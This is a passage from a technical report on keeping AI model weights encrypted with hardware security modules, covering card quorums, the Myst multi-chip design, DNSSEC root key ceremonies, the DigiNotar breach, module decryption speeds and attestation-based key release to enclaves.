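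Certification also complicates updates, because any firmware version not on the certificate needs separate validation. A developer who installs an urgent fix may therefore have to run an uncertified module for a while. For a flaw like those Ledger found, installing the fix seems clearly better than keeping the certificate. The module checks the firmware's signature at every start and retests its encryption algorithms every 24 hours, but firmware with such a flaw would still pass if Entrust had signed it.

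Surdhar also cites an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The evaluation included vulnerability testing by outsiders and a review of how Entrust develops and produces its firmware. Such outside testing is closer to what Ledger did, and a buyer should ask for its scope and date as well as the FIPS certificate.

### A key that no single chip holds

With operator cards, the whole key is inside one module whenever anyone uses it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek et al., 2017) describes a device called Myst that avoids this. Myst is designed to protect against chips with hidden malicious circuits or manufacturing errors, which testing may never detect. It uses several chips from different manufacturers, and its private key stays secret as long as at least one chip in the group is uncompromised.

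The chips create the key together. Each of three chips picks a random secret share, x₁, x₂ or x₃, and multiplies a public value G by it. The public key Y is the sum of the results:

Y = x₁G + x₂G + x₃G

The private key would be x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but no chip ever adds these numbers. Each chip sends the others a hash of its part of Y before revealing the part itself. Otherwise a malicious chip could wait for the other parts and choose its own so that the total matched a private key it held.

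To wrap a data key m, the host picks a random number r and calculates two values:

C₁ = rG and C₂ = m + rY

To unwrap it, each chip multiplies C₁ by its own share and returns the negative of the result. The host adds the three answers to C₂, which cancels rY and leaves m.

A small example modulo 17 shows the cancellation. Let G = 3, and let the chips' shares be 4, 6 and 9. Their parts of the public key are 12, 1 and 10, so Y = 6. With m = 5 and r = 7, the host gets C₁ = 4 and C₂ = 13. The chips return −16, −24 and −36, which are 1, 10 and 15 modulo 17. The host adds these to C₂ and gets 13 + 1 + 10 + 15 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17, the value of m. Anyone could calculate the shares from such small numbers by division. Myst uses points on an elliptic curve instead, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the shares from those.

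#### The prototype and its cost

Mavroudis and colleagues built a circuit board with 120 smartcard chips in 40 groups of three, with chips from different manufacturers in each group. One decryption took about 119 milliseconds. Groups of up to ten chips took less than 1% longer than a single chip, because the chips work simultaneously. Creating a key required more communication, and three chips took 303 milliseconds longer than one.

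Together the 40 groups performed 315 decryptions a second. That would be plenty for unwrapping data keys, since a developer needs one for each model it loads. But the 1% refers only to the delay. Each request occupies three chips, so the same 120 chips working separately could have handled roughly three times as many requests.

#### What spreading the trust achieves

If each chip has an independent probability p of being compromised, a group of k chips keeps its secret with probability

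1 − p^k

At p = 5%, all three chips would be compromised in one case out of 8,000. This figure depends heavily on the chips being compromised independently, and Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that buyers of ready-made chips cannot easily estimate p. All the chips also run the same Myst program, so the design has to trust that program's developer. An error in the program could expose all three shares at once, however different the chips are. None of the four attacks above used a malicious chip, and Ledger's began with software errors.

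Using chips from different manufacturers would help if the error were in one manufacturer's own chip software, but it would not protect against misuse of the key. An attacker who controls a host with permission to use Myst can still have it decrypt whatever he sends, and the decrypted data key ends up in host memory, as it does with an ordinary module.

Requiring all three chips in a group protects the key's secrecy, but it also lets a single malicious chip stop the group. The operator can copy a key to other groups in case a chip breaks, but a dishonest manufacturer would have a chip in each of those groups too. A threshold below the full group would keep the key available, but fewer dishonest chips could then reveal it.

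### The case for a single certified module

A single module is easier to run than Myst's group of chips, because a developer has one manufacturer to hold responsible, one set of firmware to update and one audit log to read. Myst's operator has to find chips with unrelated supply chains, load trustworthy software onto all of them and give each one a list of authorised hosts. Each chip can keep its own log, which makes forgery harder but gives an auditor several records to reconcile.

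Mavroudis and colleagues argue that Myst does not need its own certification because it runs proven protocols on certified chips. The IBM 4758 is a strong counterexample, since its hardware passed the most demanding tests and the attack exploited uncertified software running on it. With a certified nShield module, one evaluation at least covers both the hardware and the commands. For most developers, that and the module's simpler operation seem to outweigh the protection that Myst, a research prototype, offers against malicious chips.

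A developer who expects a state to tamper with its suppliers might decide differently, and it can get part of Myst's benefit from ordinary products. It could generate two random 256-bit strings, XOR them to form the data key, and wrap each string in a module from a different manufacturer. An attacker who fully compromised one module would learn only one string, which reveals nothing about the data key. The host would combine the strings, but it needs the data key in memory anyway to decrypt the weights. Each module could have its own cardholders. The developer would have to maintain two installations, and losing the keys in either would make the encrypted weights unreadable.

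## Records from systems in use

Two organisations left detailed public records of how they used card-protected modules. One manages the root key of the internet's domain name system and assembles its cardholders four times a year. The other, the Dutch company DigiNotar, kept some of its keys constantly active and went bankrupt in 2011 after an intruder used them. Both used their modules to make signatures rather than decrypt files, but in either case the cards make a key usable inside the module.

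### The root key of the internet's naming system

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures so that a computer can detect a forged answer. Each chain of signatures starts at the root zone, the directory of top-level domains such as .org, and computers check the root with a public key they already have. An attacker with the matching private key, called the key signing key (KSK), could forge the first signature in every chain.

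Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps this private key in hardware security modules at two sites in the United States. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, and performs the functions of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), activating a module takes at least seven people:

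1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the modules and the activation material.
3. Three of seven Crypto Officers take their credentials out of safe deposit boxes and insert them into the module one at a time, with a PIN.

The Crypto Officers come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires this independence. Each officer's credentials stay in a numbered tamper-evident bag in a deposit box inside PTI's safe, and the officer keeps an ordinary metal key to the box. A thief who steals three metal keys still has to get into the safe room. This may explain why PTI accepts a quorum of three out of seven, which leaves room for two separate quorums, contrary to Shamir's rule of thumb.

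PTI keeps encrypted backups of the private key, and rebuilding the key that decrypts them takes five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders. Like the everyday cardholders, they are outsiders, but unlike them, they take their credentials away and store them in different parts of the world. Reaching the backups also takes an administrator, a witness and a safe controller. Recovering the private key without the everyday cardholders therefore takes more people than using it with them, so PTI avoids the weakness of an nShield installation whose administrator quorum is lower than its operator quorum.

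### Four meetings a year

Verisign signs the root zone with its own key, and PTI uses a separate key only to sign Verisign's. In a single ceremony, PTI can sign everything Verisign will need for a quarter. IANA scheduled a ceremony for 13 November 2025 in Culpeper, Virginia, to cover the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025). The next took place on 11 February in El Segundo, California, where the group also had a new backup module to introduce, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026).

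IANA publishes a script before each ceremony and broadcasts the ceremony live, so outsiders can see when it departs from the script. Departures seem to be common. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, said ceremony 57 was the first in their two years in the role without an exception to the script. Most exceptions were probably small, since the quarterly signing continued.

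The pandemic caused a more serious problem. A timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish forum for network operators, shows that PTI was preparing to replace its key in 2020 when the outside cardholders became unable to travel. The restrictions continued in 2021, and face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022. Adding more cardholders would not have helped, because they all had the same problem at the same time.

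PTI has some time to handle such emergencies because Verisign always has signatures for at least 33 more days when a ceremony begins. If PTI expects trouble, it can sign further ahead than usual, keep the extra signatures itself and release them gradually, provided executives on both sides agree. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) has separate plans for absent Crypto Officers, unavailable sites, a compromised key and a lost key.

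#### New modules and a new key

IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone* explains that the manufacturer of PTI's Keyper modules was ending production. PTI had just generated a replacement key on them, in April 2023. It bought spare modules and looked for a new supplier. According to NOG.FI, PTI later abandoned the new key because of the modules' end of life.

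It started again a year later with different modules. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024) lists the group's tasks for 26 April 2024, which were to introduce the successor modules in Virginia and generate a key called KSK-2024. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 54* (2024) records that they brought the key to California inside backup modules in July. PTI published the new public key in January 2025 to give computers around the world time to obtain it.

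KSK-2024 began signing on 11 October 2026, as ICANN (2026) had announced in May. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone to plan, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. The old key is due to be revoked on 11 January 2027. PTI has also been getting rid of older hardware. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) lists two modules for destruction in April, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists two in August.

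A developer with a non-exportable key in a discontinued module would face the same problem on a smaller scale, since it would not have to notify the whole internet. It would have to unwrap every data key in the old module and rewrap it under a key in a new one. The cardholders would have to attend while the old module still worked. If the developer waited until the last module failed, it could lose its archive.

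### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a certificate authority, a company that signs certificates stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers rely on these certificates to recognise the real google.com. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the security company Fox-IT's reconstruction of the break-in at DigiNotar, written for the Dutch government.

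DigiNotar kept its private keys in nCipher netHSM 500 modules, from the product family that Entrust now sells as nShield. The module that signed certificates shared a room with eight servers that ran the certificate software. The room was behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and interlocking doors. Employees activated a private key by inserting a smartcard into the module and entering a PIN. Hoogstraaten and colleagues do not describe a quorum of cards, and they list the exact activation procedure as an open question.

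The intruder did not go near the room:

1. On 17 June 2011 he took over two public web servers that ran outdated software.
2. By 1 July he had worked his way through the office network to the servers in the secure room. They had no direct connection to the internet, so he relayed remote-desktop sessions through other machines he controlled.
3. From 2 July he experimented with the certificate software, first through its web pages and then with scripts of his own. He had administrator rights over the Windows domain to which all these servers belonged.
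4. On 10 July the software issued his first fraudulent certificate. By 20 July the logs showed 531 of them.

The DigiNotar intruder could get certificates signed without a copy of a private key, because the certificate software passed his requests to the hardware security module, which signed them as it signed DigiNotar's own. One of his scripts contained two lists of 113 requests each. He may also have tried to send commands to the module directly, since the module's driver files on one server had unusual timestamps from 2 July. The files matched the manufacturer's originals, but he could have changed them and then restored the originals.

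DigiNotar required two people to approve each customer's order, but they did so in a separate administrative program, before the order reached the certificate software. The intruder started at the certificate software, so he bypassed this check. An approval system on a developer's host would have the same weakness.

#### Why the keys were active

Certificate authorities regularly publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked. DigiNotar's servers generated these lists automatically for 62 authorities, 27 of them only for tests, and each authority had its own name and signing key. A list can be signed only while the private key is active, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that some keys had been active all the time. Leaving automatic activation on meant that nobody had to fetch a card whenever a list was due, but an intruder could also use the active keys.

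The key for CCV, an authority that issued certificates for card payments in shops, apparently stayed inactive. DigiNotar reported that CCV's card was in a vault throughout the break-in. The intruder had also taken over the CCV server and installed a password-cracking tool there, but the server's log shows no activity between 17 June and 22 July. CCV was the only authority that the investigators cleared of possible misuse.

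This is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison, because the same man attacked the same kind of server. It is still weak evidence, since the investigators had only DigiNotar's account of the vault, the intruder could have edited the log, and he may not have been interested in payment terminals.

For the other authorities, DigiNotar had no record of when employees had inserted cards. The modules kept few logs and deleted them when switched off, and DigiNotar had not followed the manufacturer's advice to store the logs on a separate server. The certificate software kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled. A notebook beside the card safe, recording when employees used the cards, might have shown that some of the keys had not been misused. Without one, nobody could rule out misuse, and the certificates from the affected authorities lost their value.

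#### The parallel with a decryption key

An intruder on a host with a loaded decryption key is in the same position as DigiNotar's intruder, but submits wrapped data keys instead of certificate requests. Requiring three cards to load DigiNotar's keys would not have prevented its losses if the company had then left the keys loaded.

The damage from unauthorized decryption is harder to repair than the damage from a fraudulent certificate, because revoking a data key does not help once an intruder has used it to decrypt a copy of the weights. DigiNotar could revoke a fraudulent certificate once it knew about it, and browser makers could stop trusting the company altogether.

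The theft of a data key is also harder to discover than a fraudulent certificate. DigiNotar noticed its break-in on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test that compared issued certificates with the company's own records. The test missed the most harmful certificate, which attackers used for weeks to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. A user found that certificate on 28 August because Google's Chrome browser ran an extra check. A stolen data key never appears in anyone's browser, so a developer would have only the internal comparison to reveal the theft.

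The DigiNotar breach shows that an intruder can obtain signatures from a module that is working correctly, but not how often this happens. The case became public because someone outside the company saw a forged certificate. A company that leaves its keys loaded for years without a break-in, or without noticing one, has nothing to report. PTI's record is also weak statistical evidence, since it comes from a single operator with unusually elaborate procedures.

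### What a quorum costs and buys

Some simple arithmetic helps to compare quorums. Suppose a developer needs three of five cards, and each holder is reachable with probability 0.9, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, so the probabilities are:

- exactly three reachable: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 7.3%
- exactly four reachable: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 32.8%
- all five reachable: 0.9⁵ = 59.0%

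They add up to 99.1%, compared with 90% if only one person had a card. The same formula gives the risk of collusion. If each holder is corrupt with probability 0.05, at least three are corrupt in about 0.12% of cases, or one in 860. The table applies these two probabilities to other quorums.

| Quorum | Enough holders reachable | Enough holders corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
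| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.98% | 0.38% |
| 5 of 7 | 97.4% | 0.0006% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

PTI's quorums look sensible in the table. It requires three of seven for a meeting that must go ahead and five of seven for a recovery it hopes to avoid.

PTI also assumes that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, and states that the chance of a group able to activate or restore the key colluding is below one in a million. For the Crypto Officers alone, the chance is 0.38%. Requiring a dishonest safe controller from each of the two pairs lowers it to about one in 28,000. Requiring a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness too lowers it to about 0.7 in a million if there are three people in each of these roles, or 1.2 in a million if there are four. Most of the protection therefore comes from requiring people in different roles, which a developer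 could copy without issuing more cards.

#### When the holders are not independent

All these figures assume that each holder's absence or dishonesty is independent of the others'. In practice, holders are absent for the same reasons, such as a holiday, a storm or a company retreat. Suppose nobody can come 2% of the time, and each holder is slightly more available the rest of the time, so that each still averages 90%. A three-of-five quorum is then unavailable 2.5% of the time instead of 0.9%, and issuing more cards cannot bring this below 2%.

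In 2020, pandemic travel restrictions affected all seven of PTI's officers, so their availability was not independent. If it were, and each officer were reachable with probability 0.9, fewer than three would be reachable about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years at four ceremonies a year.

Shared causes distort the collusion figure even more. Five employees of one company have the same managers, the same building and often the same financial worries. If there is a 1% chance that something corrupts all five together, and each still has a 5% chance overall of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Computers can also be compromised together. At DigiNotar, one set of administrator rights worked on every certificate server, and cardholders who confirm requests on laptops in a single Windows domain would be exposed in the same way. PTI's rule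 that Crypto Officers must come from outside organisations reduces this risk but makes the officers harder to assemble.

### Keys that people need every day

A quorum that fails 0.9% of the time would disrupt a quarterly ceremony about once in 29 years. AI developers need their keys much more often, because servers that run a model lose the weights from memory when they restart. If a developer has to load its key 1,000 times a year, the same quorum would fail about nine times a year. If each session takes three people half an hour, the successful sessions would take roughly 1,500 working hours a year, close to a full-time job.

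Restarts can also happen outside office hours. If each holder independently has a 0.5 probability of being reachable at three in the morning, a three-of-five quorum is available half the time. Otherwise, customers cannot use the model until the developer reaches enough holders.

Under that pressure, operators have good reason to load the key once and leave it loaded, for instance by using a persistent card set with no time-out. The collusion figure then no longer measures the main risk, because an intruder on the host doesn't need a corrupt cardholder to use the key.

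PTI avoids this by producing three months of signatures in one session, but the method doesn't work for decryption. Signatures are meant to be published, so PTI can give them to Verisign in advance without revealing anything secret. A developer who unwrapped three months of data keys in advance would have to protect the plaintext keys, which the module was supposed to make unnecessary.

PTI's routine would suit archived models better. If staff open an old model only a few times a year, three cardholders can plan the meeting weeks ahead, write down which data key they are unwrapping, and remove their cards when they finish. Models in daily use would need a separate key, because their key stays loaded.

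## How long a module would take to decrypt a model

An intruder on the host can steal a data key because the module returns it in plaintext. A developer could prevent this by keeping the key in the module and decrypting the whole weight file there, so that the host receives the weights but not the key. This is practical only if modules can decrypt bulk data fast enough, and manufacturers publish few figures on that speed.

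The example below uses a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. Its weights take up 2.1 terabytes (TB), or 2.1 × 10^12 bytes.

### Two formulas

When a manufacturer gives a module's speed in bytes per second, the loading time is

time = size / (modules × rate)

At an illustrative 100 megabytes (MB) per second, one module needs 21,000 seconds, or 5 hours 50 minutes.

Some manufacturers and cloud services count calls instead, and limit how much data (the payload) each call can carry. The formula is then

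time = (size / payload per call) / (modules × calls per second)

With 4,096 bytes per call, the file takes about 513 million calls. At 10,000 calls a second, that is about 14 hours.

Ten minutes seems a reasonable target for restarting a service that customers are waiting for. To meet it, the modules together must decrypt 3.5 gigabytes (GB) per second, which takes 35 modules at the illustrative 100 MB per second. Compressing the model to one byte per parameter would halve both the required speed and the number of modules. If the key never leaves the module, the module also has to encrypt the file, which presumably takes about as long.

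### Single commands and the bulk channel

An nShield module offers two ways to decrypt data. The Decrypt command, which also unwraps data keys, handles one piece of ciphertext at a time. For larger amounts, the host opens a bulk channel with ChannelOpen and sends the data through it piece by piece with ChannelUpdate. The channel should be faster because the module sets up the operation once instead of once per piece.

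According to Entrust's security policy, the encrypted session that carries all commands to the nShield 5s also uses AES. The module therefore has to process each byte of the weights three times, to decrypt the incoming message, decrypt the weights, and encrypt the reply.

The policy's figure of 2^20 commands a minute is an assumption about guessing logins, not a measured speed. Some copies have "220", without the superscript, but the surrounding arithmetic confirms the larger number, since a minute of guessing raises an attacker's chance of logging in from 2^−128 to 2^−108. At 1,024 bytes per command, loading the model would take almost 18 years at 220 commands a minute and about 33 hours at 2^20.

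### What manufacturers publish

A 2025 Entrust data sheet lists AES speeds for the nShield Connect XC, an older network appliance. The Base, Mid and High models encrypt 795, 7,700 and 9,700 kilobytes (KB) per second with AES-256, in pieces of 1,024 bytes.

The cipher does not seem to limit the Mid model's speed. The model is just as fast with AES-128, which does less work per byte, and its 7,700 KB per second is about 7,500 commands per second, almost exactly the rate the sheet lists for elliptic-curve signatures on that model. A fixed processing time per command, or a cap that Entrust sets for each price level, would explain both, and sending the data in larger pieces would then help.

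On the High model, AES-128 runs at 11,300 KB per second, faster than AES-256, so the cipher accounts for part of the time. AES-128 has 10 rounds and AES-256 has 14. If each command takes a fixed time plus a time proportional to the number of rounds, the two speeds imply that an AES-256 command spends about 53 microseconds on overhead and 52 on encryption. Removing all the overhead would raise the speed to about 20 MB per second, and loading the weights would still take 29 hours. This rough estimate, based on two rounded figures from sales material, suggests that the bulk channel would make the High model perhaps twice as fast.

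For the current generation, Entrust (2025) lists speeds for signing, key generation and key agreement on the nShield 5c, but not for AES. Entrust's 2026 sheet for the nShield 5s card also omits AES speed. Owners can measure it themselves with an Entrust test utility that has an option for channel encryption and can report bytes per second. A broader test suite, described in Entrust's *perfcheck*, works only in installations with the Level 2 setting, so a developer who uses the stricter Level 3 setting would need a separate test installation to run it.

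Thales (2020) claimed that its Luna A700, A750 and A790 modules perform 2,000, 10,000 and 17,000 AES-GCM transactions per second, respectively. GCM is a way of using AES that also detects tampering. An undated Thales brief lists more memory for the same three models but identical speeds. Neither document specifies how much data a transaction contains. A reseller's page, ChannelOnline's *SafeNet Luna Network Hardware Security Modules S700*, labels the 2,000 figure "small packet encryption", so the transactions can't be assumed to be large.

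AWS publishes no comparable figure for CloudHSM, and its performance page covers only RSA and elliptic-curve signing. When AWS (2024) introduced a newer module type, it advertised room for more keys and faster elliptic-curve operations. Customers can test AES on their own clusters with a tool described in AWS's *Client SDK 3*. The manual's sample output shows 821 to 845 operations per second, but only to illustrate the format.

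The table applies the formulas to these figures. All the speeds are manufacturers' claims. The table assumes that decryption is as fast as encryption, that several modules share the work perfectly, and that a Luna transaction holds 1,024 bytes.

| Module | Claimed AES speed | Time for one module to decrypt 2.1 TB | Modules for a ten-minute load |
|---|---|---|---|
| nShield Connect XC Base | 795 KB per second | 31 days | 4,403 |
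| nShield Connect XC Mid | 7,700 KB per second | 76 hours | 455 |
| nShield Connect XC High | 9,700 KB per second | 60 hours | 361 |
| Luna A700 | 2,000 transactions per second | 12 days | 1,709 |
| Luna A750 | 10,000 transactions per second | 57 hours | 342 |
| Luna A790 | 17,000 transactions per second | 34 hours | 202 |
| AWS CloudHSM | None published | Unknown | Unknown |

The Luna rows depend heavily on the assumed size. If a transaction were a single 16-byte AES block, the A790 would need 89 days.

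### Limits on each request

Larger requests would spread the overhead over more data, but every product limits their size. According to Thales' *CKM AES GCM*, a Luna module with firmware 7.9.3 or newer accepts GCM messages of up to 512 MB minus 32 bytes, so about 4,100 messages would hold the model. The module collects the whole message before it returns anything, which lets it first check the GCM tag that reveals tampering. A module that returned plaintext before checking the tag might release altered weights. The size limit does not show how fast a module can decrypt such messages. The A790 could not decrypt 17,000 of them a second, because that would be 8.7 TB per second, far more than any network port can carry.

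CloudHSM's limit is much lower. AWS's list of known issues gives a maximum AES-GCM buffer of 16,000 bytes, so the model would have to be cut into 131 million pieces. AWS suggests either doing that or using another mode, such as CBC. CBC has no tag, so someone who altered the stored file might change the weights without the module detecting it. With separate GCM pieces, the application has to keep track of them all, and unless the developer includes each piece's number in the data that its tag protects, an attacker could swap two pieces and both would still pass the check.

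Smaller pieces also require a developer to change keys more often. Each GCM encryption needs a fresh starting value, which an nShield module picks at random, and repeating a value under the same key would weaken the encryption. AWS mentions a limit of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) encryptions per key when the values are random. The example model takes 2.05 billion encryptions in 1,024-byte pieces, so a developer would have to change the key after two models. With 16,000-byte pieces, one key would be enough for 32 models.

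Cloud key services have similar limits. At Google Cloud's 64 KiB per request, a ten-minute load needs about 53,000 requests a second.

The closest published measurements are far lower. When AWS customers keep their keys outside its cloud, AWS's key service forwards each request to the customer's own key manager. Thales' *AWS XKS Performance Summary* reports tests of the company's key manager with a hardware security module behind it. One set-up handled about 500 requests a second while answering within 250 milliseconds. An earlier edition reports up to 940 requests a second on a larger computer. If each request carried 4,096 bytes, decrypting the model at that rate would take a little over six days.

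In a smaller set-up with two modules, increasing the number of simultaneous users from 20 to 30 raised the rate only from 194 to 197 requests a second, but the time within which 90% of requests finished rose from 146 to 229 milliseconds. The key manager was probably the bottleneck, since performance improved on larger computers. These speeds are ample for unwrapping data keys, the purpose of such services.

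### What a faster module could achieve

Even a module with unlimited AES speed would have to move the data in and out. The nShield 5c has two gigabit network ports, each with a nominal speed of 125 MB per second, and loading the model through both would take 2 hours 20 minutes. The 10-gigabit version could load it in 28 minutes through one port. The nShield 5s card has a four-lane PCIe 2.0 connector, which carries about 2 GB per second in each direction, so a single card would need at least 17.5 minutes and could not meet the ten-minute target.

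An ordinary server can decrypt the model much faster because modern processors have built-in AES instructions. As a rule of thumb, one core decrypts at least 1 GB per second, about as much as a hundred XC High modules. Readers can check this on their own machines with `openssl speed -evp aes-256-gcm`. At that rate, one core would need 35 minutes and sixteen cores a little over two minutes, though the disks might well be slower than the processor.

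Manufacturers do not seem to expect customers to send bulk data through a module. The AWS FAQ for CloudHSM, for example, describes envelope encryption with the data keys on the application's host.

#### Sharing the work

A developer could split the file and give each module a part, but speed does not always rise in proportion to the number of modules. In AWS's signing tests, doubling a cluster from three modules to six raised the rate from 3,000 RSA signatures a second to 5,000. A single client machine sent all the requests, which may have limited the rate. AWS's *CloudHSM best practices to maximize performance and avoid common configuration pitfalls* (2021) warns customers about this and recommends running 50 to 100 threads per application. A CloudHSM cluster can have at most 28 modules, and each would have to decrypt 125 MB per second to load the model in ten minutes.

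Card quorums limit the number of nShield modules more severely. A non-persistent three-of-five card set can serve only three modules, and three XC High modules would take 20 hours to decrypt the model. The largest possible set, with 64 cards and a quorum of three, could serve 62 modules, which would finish in just under an hour. But the developer would then have 64 cards, any three of which could load the key. To use more than 62 modules, the developer would need a persistent set or several sets.

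A slow load also undermines the quorum. If one XC High module decrypts the whole file, the last cardholder's card has to stay in the reader for two and a half days instead of a few minutes, and an intruder on the host can use the key as well throughout that time. A 20-minute time-out would unload the key when the module had decrypted less than 1% of the file.

### The module still delivers the weights

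Even if a manufacturer solved all these problems and sold a module that decrypted 3.5 GB per second, each ChannelUpdate command would still return plaintext weights to the host. An intruder on the host could copy them without the key for as long as the host runs the model. Preventing this requires decrypting the weights somewhere the host cannot read.

Sending the file through the module has some value, because the intruder has to move terabytes out instead of a 32-byte data key. A slow module also limits how much of the archive he can open. Decrypting ten archived models of this size would keep one XC High module busy for 25 days, and somebody might notice. If the module returned data keys instead, he could unwrap all ten keys in well under a second.

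This might justify a wait of two or three days for a model that staff open twice a year, provided someone can guard the card and the host the whole time. The wait seems hard to justify for a model in daily use. A faster module would shorten it, but would also let an intruder decrypt the model sooner.

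## Where weights are decrypted after the module releases a key

A module would take hours or days to decrypt a large model, so developers usually decrypt it on another machine, which needs the data key. The module can return the data key to the host in plaintext, or re-encrypt it so that only a processor enclave or an accelerator can decrypt it. A processor enclave is a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates from the rest of the host, including the operating system. The developer can also run its own signed program inside the module.

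The long-term key stays in the module in all four cases. The table shows what an intruder who controls the host can read, and what else the developer has to trust.

| Where decryption happens | Data key in host memory | Weights in host memory | What the developer must also trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the host | Plaintext | Plaintext | All the software on the host |
| In a processor enclave | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, but plaintext if they go on to an unprotected accelerator | The processor, its manufacturer and the enclave's code |
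| In an accelerator | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | The accelerator, its manufacturer and its code, and often a processor enclave too |
| In the module, by signed code | Wrapped | Plaintext once the module returns them | The signed program and whoever can sign a new one |

An enclave usually occupies part of the host's own RAM, so the data key enters host memory, but in a form the intruder cannot read. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report for NIST, calls this approach confidential computing and describes it as extending encryption to data in use.

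### Decrypting on the host

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format for weights that software on the host decrypts. The format extends Safetensors, a popular format in which a readable header lists the model's tensors (its arrays of weights) and the data follow. To save a model, the software encrypts each tensor with AES-256 under its own random data key and wraps all the data keys under one master key. It then puts the wrapped keys and the access rules in the header and signs the header.

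Loading a model takes four steps:

1. The loader, a program on the host, checks the header's signature and the rules that apply locally.
2. It sends the header to a key broker, a server that decides who may have a key, along with any evidence about the host that the rules require.
3. The broker checks the signature and its own rules, then returns the master key.
4. The loader unwraps a tensor's data key and decrypts the tensor when a program first needs it. It keeps the plaintext in memory for later use.

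An intruder on the host can alter the loader to skip the local rules, so only the broker's rules restrict him. The broker must also check the signature against a public key it already trusts. Otherwise, because the header contains the location of the signing key, an intruder could write more permissive rules and sign them himself.

The host receives the master key here, so an intruder can copy the equivalent of the long-term key rather than a single data key. A developer could instead keep the master key in a module and have the module unwrap the data keys. The largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested has 707 tensors, so the module would have 707 keys to unwrap, which even a slow module could probably do in a second or two.

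The format does protect a stolen file, which is the threat Zhu and colleagues set out to address. They assume the thief has no keys and the broker is trustworthy. The thief can still read the tensors' names and shapes in the header, and so learn much of the model's architecture.

#### The cost of loading

Zhu and colleagues measured how long two common programs took to load Qwen3-32B, a model of about 65 GB. Encryption raised the loading time from 21 to 108 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers and from 7.6 to 112 seconds in vLLM. It had little effect on speed once the model was running.

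Copying data accounted for most of the extra time. For one tensor of about 300 MB, decryption took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds. Copying the encrypted data took 45% of the time, and converting the result into a Python object took another 41%. A better program could avoid much of this. If loading time rose in proportion to size, the prototype would need about an hour for the 2.1 TB model, but decryption alone would take just over six minutes.

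The comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown for a server that has just started. The files were on an ordinary hard disk, which could not have delivered 65 GB in 7.6 seconds, so the operating system presumably already had them in memory. Reading them from the disk would have taken several minutes with or without encryption.

Developers can also encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting 10% of them added about 5% to the time needed to save an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that partial encryption could give strong confidentiality if it covers the valuable tensors, but they did not test whether a thief could reconstruct those tensors or use the model without them.

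### Releasing a key only to approved code

To release a data key to an enclave, the module or a broker in front of it has to distinguish the enclave from an ordinary program that an intruder has written. It relies on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes such an exchange in the Weight Custody Manifest, a specification from the company OPAQUE. With a module holding the long-term key, the exchange would go as follows:

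1. The host starts the enclave, and the processor computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code it has loaded.
2. The enclave creates a key pair and asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker uses only once.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and the enclave's public key. If the rules require an approved accelerator, it supplies signed evidence too.
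4. The broker checks the signatures, the manufacturer's certificates and whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them. It also compares the measurement with the developer's list of approved code.
5. If everything matches, the module unwraps the data key, and the module or the broker encrypts it under the enclave's public key.
6. The host passes the result to the enclave, which alone has the private key to open it.

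Each item in the report blocks a different attack. If the report didn't include the public key, an intruder could forward a genuine report with his own public key attached. The challenge stops him from reusing a report from an earlier launch whose private key he has since stolen. The measurement stops him from getting the data key by adding a line to the enclave's program that prints it.

Cardholders decide when the long-term key is available, but a card quorum does not prevent misuse of the key once it is loaded. The module solves this problem by using attestation to release data keys only to approved enclaves. An intruder on the host can still submit any wrapped data key, but he gets back ciphertext that he cannot decrypt.

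#### AWS as an example

AWS offers this kind of release through its key service and Nitro Enclaves. A Nitro enclave is a small virtual machine that uses processor cores and memory taken from the customer's server. It has no disk or network connection of its own, so the server forwards all the enclave's messages.

The customer writes a key policy that permits decryption only for an enclave with a particular measurement. The enclave obtains a signed attestation document containing its measurement and public key, and sends the document to the key service with the wrapped data key. The service checks the document against the policy and unwraps the data key. It then returns the data key encrypted under the enclave's public key, so the server that forwards the reply cannot read the key.

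The policy must require attestation. If another rule allows the server's account to decrypt without it, an intruder can omit the attestation document and receive the data key in plaintext. Nitro Enclaves protect against an intruder on the customer's server, but the customer still has to trust AWS, which runs the key service, builds the enclave system and signs the attestation documents.

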